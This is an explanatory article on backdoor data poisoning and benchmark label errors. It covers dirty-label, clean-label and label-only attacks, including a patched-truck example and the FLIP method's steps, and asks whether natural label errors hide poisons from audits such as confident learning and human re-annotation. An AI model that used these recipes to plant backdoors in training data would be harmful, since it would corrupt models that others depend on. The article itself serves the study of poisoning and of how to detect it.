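# Label errors in benchmark datasets as cover for mislabeled poison samples

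## Dirty-label poisons, label errors and the case for cover

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change what a machine learning model does. Some of these attacks depend on plainly wrong labels, such as "bird" on a picture of a truck, and researchers have mostly assumed that anyone who checked the data would notice them. But popular datasets also contain many accidental label errors, and a few deliberate ones might go unnoticed among them.

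### How a backdoor gets into a model

A labeled training set is a list of examples, each paired with the answer the model should learn to give. CIFAR-10, a dataset used often in this literature, pairs each of its 50,000 small training photographs with one of ten class names, including truck, bird, deer and frog. The training algorithm repeatedly compares the model's guesses with the labels and adjusts the model to make them match more closely. Because the algorithm has no other way to check which answers are correct, a truck labeled "bird" pushes the model toward answering "bird".

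Outsiders often supply the data, the labels or both. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) write that models need so much data that developers automate and outsource its collection, and no trustworthy person supervises the process.

An attacker with that access can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that the model shows only when a chosen pattern, word or feature, called the trigger, is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. The usual quality check would miss this because it measures accuracy on held-out images, none of which has the sticker. Gu and colleagues gave their attacker control of the whole training process. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, by Chen, Liu and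 colleagues (2017), the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the data and only adds a few examples to the training set of a face recognition system. A pair of reading glasses can then serve as the trigger.

Wrong labels can also do harm without a backdoor. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats plain label flipping as a separate attack, in which the attacker relabels some malicious records as benign, without using a trigger, to make the model less accurate overall. This damage tends to show up in an ordinary accuracy test, but a backdoor mostly doesn't, so the training data is an important place to look for one.

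### One poisoned image

To poison CIFAR-10, an attacker might overwrite a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of a truck image with a black-and-white pattern, change the label from "truck" to "bird", and put the pair back in the training set. The truck is still easy to recognize. The attacker does the same to perhaps a hundred images picked at random, labeling them all "bird". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) illustrates the standard attack with this kind of corner pattern and "bird" as the target.

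During training, the model learns from thousands of clean trucks that wheels and a cab mean "truck". That rule gives the wrong answer on the poisoned truck, just as what the model has learned about ships and horses fails on the other poisoned images. All hundred poisoned images share the patch, so the easiest way to fit them is to learn that the patch means "bird". The attacker can then add the patch to any photograph and expect the model to label it "bird".

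The attack depends on the wrong label. When Turner and colleagues used the same recipe only on images that already belonged to the target class, the attack was ineffective. If a model can already recognize the bird, learning the patch does little to reduce its training loss.

Two numbers describe an attack like this. The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisons, a poison being any training example that the attacker has altered or added in order to change the model's behavior. A hundred poisons in 50,000 examples is a poison rate of 0.2%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. In Turner and colleagues' definition it is

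Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

where x is a test image, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the trained model and t the target class. The condition leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, since a model that calls a bird a bird has shown nothing. Other papers count only triggered images from one source class, say dogs that the attacker wants the model to call cats. On that count even an honest model scores above zero, as Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, point out, because it mistakes some dogs for cats with no attacker involved.

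### Dirty labels, clean labels and untouched images

The truck is a dirty-label poison, meaning its label is wrong to a human observer. Turner and colleagues thought this a crucial weakness. They wrote that the standard attack's labels are often "blatantly" wrong and would raise suspicion as soon as a person looked, and they supported this with a small inspection test. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) makes the same point with a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech".

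This worry drove researchers to develop clean-label poisons, whose labels look right. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) objected that most earlier attacks required some control over labels, so they didn't apply to datasets where human reviewers label each example "as it appears to the eye". In their own attack, the attacker imperceptibly alters a picture of a frog so that the model's internal representation of it resembles that of one particular airplane image. A reviewer sees a frog and labels it "frog", so the poison passes review. A model trained on this image and label may then classify the airplane as a frog. The attack uses no trigger and works on one chosen test image.

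Turner and colleagues applied the idea to backdoors. They slightly distorted images of real birds to make them hard for a model to classify, added the patch, and kept the correct label. The distortion makes the bird's own features unreliable, so the model learns to use the patch instead.

Clean-label backdoors generally need a higher poison rate and succeed less often than dirty-label ones, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). If dirty labels could pass inspection, much of the extra effort of a clean-label attack would be unnecessary, and a defender who prepared mainly for clean-label attacks would have left the easier route open.

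A label-only attack goes the other way: the attacker changes labels and leaves every image untouched. It suits a dishonest annotator, who receives the developer's own pictures and sends back only class names. That such an attacker could plant a backdoor is surprising, because the trigger never appears in the training data. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, do it with a method called FLIP, which has three steps:

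- The attacker trains some models privately on a conventionally poisoned copy of the dataset, patches included, and records how their parameters change along the way.
- The attacker then searches for labels on the clean images that would push a model along the same path.
- The search yields graded preferences among classes. The attacker flips the labels of the images for which a wrong class most outscores the right one, up to a chosen number.

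*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes a simpler attack, which relies on a feature that some of the images already have. If every picture taken on a cloudy day carried the attacker's label, a model might learn to predict that label from clouds. The actual attack uses a less obvious pattern in the pixels, which the attacker can later add to other images.

The poisons in a label-only attack are normally dirty-label poisons too, since a person who looked at the image would choose a different label. A reviewer can catch them only by the label, whereas the image of the patched truck also has an odd corner.

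*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) proposes treating the distinction between dirty-label and clean-label poisons as a matter of degree, measured by how often people would disagree with the label. A truck labeled "bird" is near the dirty end of that scale, and a blurred cat labeled "dog" is somewhere in the middle, where honest annotators also make mistakes.

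### The argument that natural errors hide poisons

Jha and colleagues argue that crowd workers vary in quality and submit noisy labels, so a colluding group could easily mislabel a dataset "without being noticed". They offer this only as brief motivation for studying label-only attacks. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* goes slightly further. It plots the true classes of the images whose labels the attacker falsified, finds them fairly scattered, and concludes that defenders would have extreme difficulty noticing so small a fraction of the data. It infers this from the chart and doesn't test any detection method. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that dirty-label poisons are often the easiest family to detect, but that many may escape when the dataset is large, noisy or weakly curated.

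Some terms are needed to state the argument exactly. A label error is a label that does not fit its example, whatever the cause. A natural label error is one that an annotator or an automatic process made without intent to harm. A label audit is any check of training labels, whether by random sampling, algorithmic ranking or human review. The argument then runs:

1. Widely used datasets contain many natural label errors.
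2. An attack needs only a few poisons.
3. A label audit cannot tell a dirty-label poison from a natural label error.
4. So dirty-label poisons pass the audit.

The first premise seems generally true, though error rates and the ways of counting them differ between datasets. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) puts the share of incorrect labels at about 12% in the validation set of ImageNet-1k, probably the best-known benchmark in image recognition.

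The second premise, that the poisons are few, depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisons alongside some 600,000 clean examples, a poison rate below 0.01%. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that the number needed hardly changes as the clean data grows, so the poisons make up a smaller share of a larger dataset. Label-only attacks need more poisons. FLIP's main result on CIFAR-10 uses 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training set. "Few" therefore has to mean few relative to the natural label errors. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* acknowledges that a dataset with too many wrong labels looks suspicious for its poor quality alone.

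Most of the disagreement should be about the third premise. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about how the data is structured, a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. In their example, they paste hats onto correctly labeled pictures of cats, and hats become a trigger for "cat". Nothing marks those images as an attack, since cats in hats are odd but possible. This result does not establish the premise, because a dirty-label poison also has a label that contradicts its picture, and a reviewer can see the contradiction without knowing that triggers exist.

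The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true. An audit that cannot distinguish poisons from natural label errors may still distinguish both from correct labels, and so remove both. The argument also requires that the audit leave in place many label errors of every kind, or at least the poisons.

Natural errors could plausibly bring that about in a few ways. They lengthen the list of suspect labels, so a team with a fixed budget may stop before it reaches the poisons. A team that expects one label in twenty to be wrong may also find about that many errors in a sample and accept the dataset as it is. And the errors may make the detection algorithm less accurate if it was trained on the same faulty labels. Each of these effects depends on the particular audit and may not occur.

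### Three outcomes of an audit

For any one poison, an audit can end in three ways. The audit may miss it, and the poison goes into training. The audit may flag it, and somebody corrects the label or deletes the example as an ordinary mistake. Or somebody may recognize it as part of an attack. "Cover" here means the degree to which natural label errors make a dirty-label poison harder to find or harder to recognize as deliberate, and they can do one without the other.

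A reviewer can correct a label without knowing why it is wrong. The reviewers Shafahi and colleagues had in mind would see a patched truck labeled "bird" and change the label to "truck", which disarms the poison even if they never wonder who wrote "bird". Automated defenses can work the same way. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposes a mechanism that finds suspicious data points and relabels them. The defender in Dey and Islam's experiments sees only images and labels, deletes what looks wrong before training starts, and has no signal that anyone attacked the dataset.

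Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images contains 2,500 natural label errors and 100 dirty-label poisons. A team with enough time and money checks every label and corrects all 2,600 wrong ones. It records an unremarkable error rate of 5.2% and trains its model. The attack fails because the team corrected the poisons along with the other errors, but nobody knows it took place because the natural errors gave it cover.

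A reviewer who checks only a small sample might still come across three vehicles with the same checkered corner, all labeled "bird", and conclude that somebody planted them. The audit has then flagged only three of a hundred poisons, but the team can find the rest by searching for the patch. A label-only attack leaves no such clue in the images, so any pattern has to be in the labels, such as which classes are mislabeled as which, or which annotator submitted the errors.

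An attacker would much prefer the second outcome to the third. A team that believes it is correcting honest mistakes has no reason to drop the annotator who made them, distrust that person's other work, or test the finished model for a backdoor. The team may also stop early. If it corrects 60 of the 100 poisons and decides the dataset is clean enough, the other 40 go into training, and by the second premise 40 might suffice.

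## Counting label errors with confident learning

The argument for cover starts from the premise that popular datasets contain many natural label errors. People could test this by checking every label, but that takes a lot of work. Larson and Leach (2026) report in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that seven student volunteers needed about two years to review the 400,000 labels of one collection of scanned documents. The best-known survey of label errors took less work because an algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people checked only those.

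Confident learning uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate how many labels are wrong and which ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) described the method in *Confident Learning* and released it as a free software package, cleanlab.

### From probabilities to an error rate

Confident learning needs the dataset's labels and, for each example, a model's predicted probability for every class. These probabilities have to be out-of-sample, meaning they come from a model that was not trained on that example. A model trained on a truck labeled "bird" may have memorized the label, in which case its agreement would not be evidence that the label is correct.

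Cross-validation supplies such probabilities. The auditor splits the dataset into, say, four parts, trains a model on three of them and records its predictions on the fourth. After four rounds, each with a different part left out, every example has a prediction from a model that never saw it. The method then takes five steps:

1. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" among all the examples labeled "dog".
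2. Build a table of given labels against likely true labels. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their own threshold. If there are several, take the most probable one, and if there are none, leave the example out. Then add one to the cell for that given label and that likely class.
3. Calibrate the table. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of examples that carry that label, then divide everything by the size of the dataset. The result estimates the joint distribution, which is the share of the dataset that has each combination of given and true label.
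4. Add up the cells off the diagonal, where the given and the true label differ. The sum is the estimated error rate.
5. Rank the examples by normalized margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. If the estimated rate implies 200 errors, flag the 200 examples with the lowest margins.

In symbols, let C(i, j) be the number of examples with given label i and likely true label j, n(i) the number of examples labeled i, and n the size of the dataset. The calibrated table is

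Q(i, j) = [ C(i, j) / Σₖ C(i, k) ] × n(i) / n

and the estimated error rate is the sum of Q(i, j) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

Each class has its own threshold because models tend to be more confident about some classes than others. If a model gives a typical dog a 0.95 probability of being a dog, but a typical wolf only a 0.60 probability of being a wolf, then 0.60 for "wolf" is fairly strong evidence of a wolf. A rule that took the most probable class would count too many dogs.

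### A worked example

The probabilities in this table are invented. Six of the ten images carry the label "cat" and four the label "dog".

| Image | Given label | Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Likely true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| B | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat |
| C | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| D | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat |
| E | cat | 0.40 | 0.60 | left out |
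| F | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| G | dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | dog |
| H | dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | dog |
| I | dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | dog |
| J | dog | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat |

The threshold for "cat" is the average cat probability of A to F, 4.20 / 6 = 0.70. The threshold for "dog" is the average dog probability of G to J, 2.60 / 4 = 0.65. Image E reaches neither threshold, so it is not counted.

Of the five counted images labeled "cat", four are likely cats and one is a likely dog. Six images carry that label, so calibration turns 4 and 1 into 4.8 and 1.2. In effect it assumes that E divides between the two classes in the same proportion as the others. The row for "dog" has three likely dogs and one likely cat, and it already adds up to four. Dividing by ten gives

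| | True cat | True dog |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled cat | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Labeled dog | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The estimated error rate is 0.12 + 0.10 = 22%, or about two images in ten, so the method flags the two images with the lowest margins, F (0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80) and J (0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60). E has the third-lowest margin, −0.20, and is not flagged. If E is really a dog, the audit has missed an error that simply comparing labels with predictions would have caught.

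### The assumption about errors

The method assumes what Northcutt and colleagues call class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of a given wrong label depends only on the true class of the example. Leopards may be labeled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard is equally likely to be labeled "jaguar", whether the photograph is sharp or blurred.

Real annotators don't quite fit the class-conditional assumption, under which the probability of a label error depends only on the example's true class. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes this assumption as a simplification that researchers adopt because they don't understand the real causes of annotation errors well. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) measures how much error probabilities vary among examples of the same class. This measure would be zero if the assumption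 held exactly, but it was above zero in all of the benchmark's settings.

Human labels also give direct evidence that natural label errors collect on images that other people also find hard. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images that about 51 people each had labeled, and drew one person's label at random for each image. Of the wrong labels, 62% fell on images where fewer than 90% of the annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the right labels.

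An attacker can depart much further from the assumption. In the patch attack on CIFAR-10, a truck gets the label "bird" if it carries the patch and keeps its own label otherwise, so whether an image is mislabeled depends almost entirely on the patch and not on the true class. In FLIP, the label-only attack by Jha and colleagues, the attacker uses a computed score to choose individual images to mislabel. An attacker who flipped labels at random within a class would satisfy the assumption, and would probably be easier to find.

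The method's guarantee depends on this. Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others if errors are class-conditional and the model's probabilities, though imperfect, fall on the correct side of the thresholds. A backdoor can also violate the second condition. With a hundred patched images and four-part cross-validation, each model trains on about 75 of them. If that is enough for the model to associate the patch with "bird", it will give a high probability of "bird" to the patched trucks held out of its training data, so their "bird" labels will look correct.

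### The survey of ten datasets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten of the most cited public datasets (six image, three text and one audio). They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check the items the algorithm flagged. Five workers saw each item alongside typical examples of its given class and of the class the algorithm proposed. Each worker chose the given label, the proposed label, both or neither. An item counted as a label error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label.

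| Dataset | What it holds | Items | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 classes | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation) | photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
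| QuickDraw | doodles from an online game | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 5.1 million (estimated) | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 390,338 (estimated) | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The workers checked random samples of the flagged items for two datasets, 2,500 from QuickDraw and 1,000 from Amazon Reviews, and Northcutt and colleagues scaled up the results. Across the ten datasets, workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags, and the average error rate was at least 3.3%. The checking cost $1,623 in total.

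Label error rates vary widely between datasets. Northcutt and colleagues link lower rates to simpler tasks and more careful human curation, and higher rates to automated collection. Someone poisoning QuickDraw would therefore have far more natural errors to hide among than someone poisoning MNIST.

"Error" is also a broad term here. Workers agreed that the proposed label was right for 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet. They thought both labels fitted 597 of the images and neither fitted 293, and no answer won a majority for the other 598. In CIFAR-10, they agreed on a different label for only 18 of the 54 errors. A truck labeled "bird" would resemble those 18 much more than the disputed ones.

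At the survey's error rates, about 270 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels would be wrong, and about 90 of those would be plainly wrong, with an agreed replacement. An attacker with a hundred patched images would roughly double the number of plainly wrong labels. FLIP's 1,000 flipped labels would outnumber all the natural errors by nearly four to one. The survey misses some errors, so these ratios are probably too high, but CIFAR-10 still seems too clean to give a thousand bad labels much cover.

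The three text datasets take their labels from existing data rather than from annotators. In 20news, the label is the newsgroup where someone posted the message. In IMDB, a rating of 4 or less out of 10 makes a review negative and 7 or more makes it positive. In Amazon Reviews, the label is the number of stars, and Northcutt and colleagues left out two-star and four-star reviews as too ambiguous. Label errors in the two review datasets are therefore mostly mismatches between a person's rating and their words. The 2019 paper by Northcutt and colleagues lists some from Amazon Reviews, including a five-star review with the words "don't waist your money on this".

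Many of the confirmed text errors are also disputed. Of the 725 in IMDB, the workers reached no majority on 552 and agreed on the opposite label for the other 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the dataset.

### Why the rates are lower bounds

Workers saw only the images the algorithm had flagged, so the rates leave out any errors it missed. To find out how many there were, Northcutt and colleagues reviewed part of the ImageNet validation set more thoroughly. They drew one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes, and one flagged image from each class that had any. The three researchers and an experienced data labeler judged the images without knowing which had been flagged. They spent about 67 seconds on each image, compared with five seconds for a Mechanical Turk worker.

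Reviewers found label errors in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. The flags were therefore informative, but 89% of the ImageNet validation set was unflagged, so the errors in unflagged images amount to about 14% of all images. Adding the 6% already confirmed brings the total close to 20%. People who later re-annotated ImageNet got somewhat different figures, partly because they defined errors differently.

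An audit of only the flagged images would thus have left more than two thirds of the errors in place. Most of these were mild, though. Of the 160 errors in unflagged images, 91 were images that fitted both labels on offer, and only 32 had a clearly better label. But because there are so many unflagged images, those 32 correspond to nearly 3% of the validation set, compared with about 2% for the same kind of error among flagged images. This rough estimate suggests that confident learning also missed more than half of the clear-cut errors.

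The rates are lower bounds only if errors include disputed items and pictures that fit two labels. The survey's estimates of plainly wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and IMDB are much lower, so the rates are not lower bounds on that narrower kind of error.

### From test sets to training sets

Seven of the ten error rates come from test or validation sets, which developers use to evaluate a finished model, whereas poisons sit in the training set. The survey is therefore indirect evidence that label errors can hide poisons, and how well it supports that claim depends on whether training sets contain errors at similar rates.

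Training sets may contain more label errors than test sets. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) notes that people usually check training sets less carefully. When one procedure labels all the data before it is split, the error rates should be about the same. Larson and Leach's full review of RVL-CDIP supports this, finding label errors in 10.45% of the training documents and 10.8% of the test documents. Caltech-256, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews have no official test set, so the survey covered the whole of each dataset, including anything a developer would train on.

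In the 2019 paper, Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 randomly chosen images that the method had flagged in the ImageNet training set and found real problems of some kind with 58% of them. Many of the problems lay in the classes rather than in the individual image. For example, the method counted 645 images labeled "projectile" as likely missiles, but a missile is a projectile. The researchers also found blatant errors in the MNIST training set, which most researchers had presumed to be free of errors.

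So natural label errors do seem common in training sets. But few of the ImageNet cases resemble a truck labeled "bird", since confusing missiles with projectiles is a very different kind of error.

### How close the counts come to known errors

Testing a counting method properly requires a dataset whose errors are already known. Li and colleagues used several, mainly CIFAR-10N, a set of new human labels for the CIFAR-10 training images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced it together with a CIFAR-100 version. Mechanical Turk workers supplied the new labels, and comparing these with the original labels shows which new ones are wrong. Li and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 labels per image, and Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web labeled by search term.

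Li and colleagues ran confident learning with four-fold cross-validation and evaluated it on 5,000 images from each dataset. The last column in the table below is calculated from the other three.

| Labels | True error rate | Estimated rate | Flags that were right | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, cleanest set | 8.3% | 5.8% | 92% | 64% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest set | 39.4% | 34.3% | 93% | 81% |
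| CIFAR-10H, one annotator | 5.2% | 4.1% | 83% | 66% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 34.7% | 84% | 70% |
| Food-101N | 19.2% | 19.8% | 46% | 48% |

On the CIFAR labels, the estimates are somewhat low but usable, and the method finds between about two thirds and four fifths of the errors. On Food-101N, the estimate is almost exactly right, but only because the correct labels that the method flags happen to offset the errors it misses. More than half of the flagged labels are correct, so an auditor who relied on the total would learn little about which labels to fix.

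The method flagged 0.3% of the original labels in CIFAR-10 and 4.6% in CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues treat the original labels as correct, but some of the flagged ones may be real errors, since the 2021 survey found label errors in the test sets.

Confident learning performed much worse in Larson and Leach's study of the RVL-CDIP test set, where their reviewers judged 11.8% of the labels wrong or doubtful. It estimated the share at between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on which of eleven models supplied the probabilities, and flagged less than a quarter of the bad labels. With the most accurate model, it flagged the fewest, about one in ten.

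They attribute this to systematic errors in RVL-CDIP. Nobody had published definitions of its 16 categories, and the same confusions recur throughout the data. When the reviewers chose a new label for a document labeled "letter", it was "memo" 84% of the time. A model trained on enough memos labeled "letter" learns to classify memos as letters, so its predictions match the wrong labels it is supposed to expose. Cross-validation can't help because the held-out data contains the same kinds of errors as the training data.

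RVL-CDIP contains something close to an accidental backdoor. Several hundred of its pages show only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of them are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11 with other labels. The classifiers had learned to link a recurring visual pattern to an arbitrary label, so confident learning would have treated the "advertisement" labels on these pages as correct.

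Li and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a controlled test. When they flipped about 20% of CIFAR-10 labels to random classes, confident learning found nearly all of them, and 96% of its flags were correct. They then changed about as many labels to a fixed similar class, such as truck to automobile and bird to airplane. The method found 67% of these, and 77% of its flags were correct. On CIFAR-100, with 39.9% of labels changed to a similar class, it estimated that 47.4% were wrong, and 44% of its flags were incorrect.

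These tests suggest that the consistency of label errors matters at least as much as their number. Scattered errors are easy to find, but a model can learn repeated errors as if they were correct labels. Backdoor attacks depend on repetition, so a high detection rate for scattered human errors is weak evidence that a method will also detect poison samples.

### Auditing a model that has already fitted its labels

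Cross-validation takes a lot of compute because it requires training several extra models. A method that takes less compute is to look for training examples with a high loss under the finished model, meaning that the model assigns their given labels a low probability. However, high loss is a useful sign of label errors only early in training.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) follows multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, as they come to memorize wrong labels. With 20% of the labels corrupted, the network predicted the original, correct class for 96% of the corrupted examples after five passes through the data. Memorization began at around the tenth pass. After 200 passes, the network had memorized 96% to 98% of the wrong labels across the noise levels tested. Memorized wrong labels have a low loss, as correct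 labels do, so loss can no longer be used to tell them apart.

In Li and colleagues' image experiments, models trained for 40 passes predicted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels in their training data. Counting disagreements between predictions and labels then gave estimated error rates of 0% to 1.9% on CIFAR-10, where the true rates were 8% to 58%. After two passes, the same count was within 2.6 percentage points of the true rate.

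However, an auditor who can monitor the training run may not need cross-validation. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared scores from models that had trained on the example with scores from models that had not. Out-of-sample scores were not consistently better, although confident learning did benefit from out-of-sample predictions. The most reliable method averaged the model's probabilities over the whole training run, including the early passes before memorization.

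Li and colleagues propose a gradient-based audit for the common case where the auditor has only the final model and its training data. An example's gradient describes how each model parameter would have to change to fit the label better. Once the model has memorized a label, the gradient becomes very small, but the relative sizes of the changes still depend on both the image and the label. The gradient for a cat labeled "dog" combines the internal activity of a cat picture with the error signal for "dog", so it resembles neither the gradients of ordinary cats nor those of ordinary dogs.

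The audit works as follows:

- For each training example, take the absolute size of every entry in the gradient, for selected layers, and scale the entries to add up to one.
- Average these patterns over all the examples that carry each label.
- Find the other class whose average the example resembles most, and recompute the example's pattern as if it had that label.
- Flag the example if the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old one.

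On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, this audit flagged 72% of the wrong labels after the model had fitted 99% of them, and 97% of its flags were correct. Checking for disagreements between the model's predictions and the labels found 1% of the errors. The audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while the extra models that confident learning needs took roughly 23 minutes of computing. The audit also worked better on labels moved to a similar class, finding 86% of them on CIFAR-10.

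Confident learning still undercounts human label errors. It estimated an error rate of 28.9% on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, where the true rate was 39.4%, and 4.5% on the cleanest, where it was 8.3%. It did much worse on text. When nearly 40% of the labels were wrong, the audit of a fitted language model usually reported between 1% and 12%, so a developer who trusted that figure would think a very noisy dataset was fairly clean.

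## Image datasets re-annotated by people

People can also count label errors by relabeling every image, which is slower than checking only the ones an algorithm flags. The most thorough such project for the ImageNet validation set, ReImageNet, rejects about 12% of the original labels. The 2021 survey of ten datasets confirmed errors in 5.83% of the same images.

The survey counted an image as an error if it fitted both proposed labels, but ReImageNet does not. Without those images, the survey's rate would be about 4.6%, so the error rate from full relabeling is more than twice as high.

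### How the ReImageNet team worked

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes the project, which a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague ran with seven annotators it had recruited and trained. They were not experts at telling species apart, but they could take their time and look things up. The work went roughly as follows:

1. The team sorted the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that each annotator saw easily confused classes together.
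2. Before labeling anything, annotators studied the images in each class and wrote a working definition. Class names were often misleading. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", officially a spike of grain, mostly contains corn.
3. For each image, the annotator drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight and belonged to any of the 1,000 classes. The screen also showed a model's 20 best guesses, with example pictures.
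4. From time to time the team gave several annotators the same images without telling them, compared the answers, and sent anyone below standard back to revise their work.

Annotators are still making a second pass, checking their labels against suggestions from newer models. The team expects only minor changes.

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One listed class, matching the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
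| Several listed classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One listed class, and the original label is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several listed classes, and the original label is none of them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No listed class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows make up the 12%. The share of images without any fitting class was similar in the group's earlier, partial re-annotation, which covered 625 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) puts that earlier share at about 5%.

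A truck labeled "bird" would belong in the third row, with the 5.5%, but that row also contains much subtler mistakes. One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which non-experts would find almost indistinguishable from the viper. The team determined the species by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Many of the mislabeled images seem hard to classify. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 matched the annotators' answer for 81% of the images in the first row but only 46% in the third. It should have matched far more in the third row if that row consisted mainly of obvious errors, such as trucks labeled "bird".

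### Why the re-annotations disagree

Three teams re-annotated ImageNet validation images in 2020, before ReImageNet. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues) produced new labels for the whole validation set. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues) re-annotated 10,000 of the images, and a team led by Vaishaal Shankar re-annotated 20,000.

| Re-annotation | Images covered | Original label rejected | No label assigned | Several labels |
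|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar's team | 20,000 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 18.3% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 9.1% | 6.3% | 14.9% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 21.6% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% | 33.3% |

The shares, calculated from image counts in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, differ a lot even though they are supposed to measure the same quantity. The teams also disagree about individual images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared the three earlier efforts and the 2021 survey. In the validation set, 57% of the images had been reviewed by more than one study, but the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the set. Within that third, the original label was correct for nearly 94% of the images. So the errors on which all the reviewers agree can't number much more than 1,000, or 2% of the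 validation set.

The differences arise partly because people didn't always look at every image. Beyer and colleagues used six models to suggest labels and kept the original label, without human review, wherever all six agreed with it. This settled about half the images. For the rest, five raters said whether each suggested object was present, and a statistical method combined their answers according to how reliable each rater seemed. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote, because ordinary raters often can't tell species apart. Both rules favor the original label, and if all six models had learned the same labeling mistake, no rater would have seen the affected images.

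The teams also defined a wrong label differently. Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators to name every object in the image and then pick the main one. In 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. Those labels are wrong only if a label has to name the main object, rather than any object in the image. By that stricter standard the error rate would be about 20%, since the annotators' main label matched ImageNet's for about 80% of all the images in the study.

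Some of those mismatches are probably the annotators' mistakes. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and Tsipras and colleagues used untrained workers. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* tests a strong classifier on the single-object images whose original label those workers rejected. The classifier's predictions match the workers' labels on 16% of these images and ReImageNet's labels on 77%. Many of the rejected labels were therefore probably right, or at least defensible.

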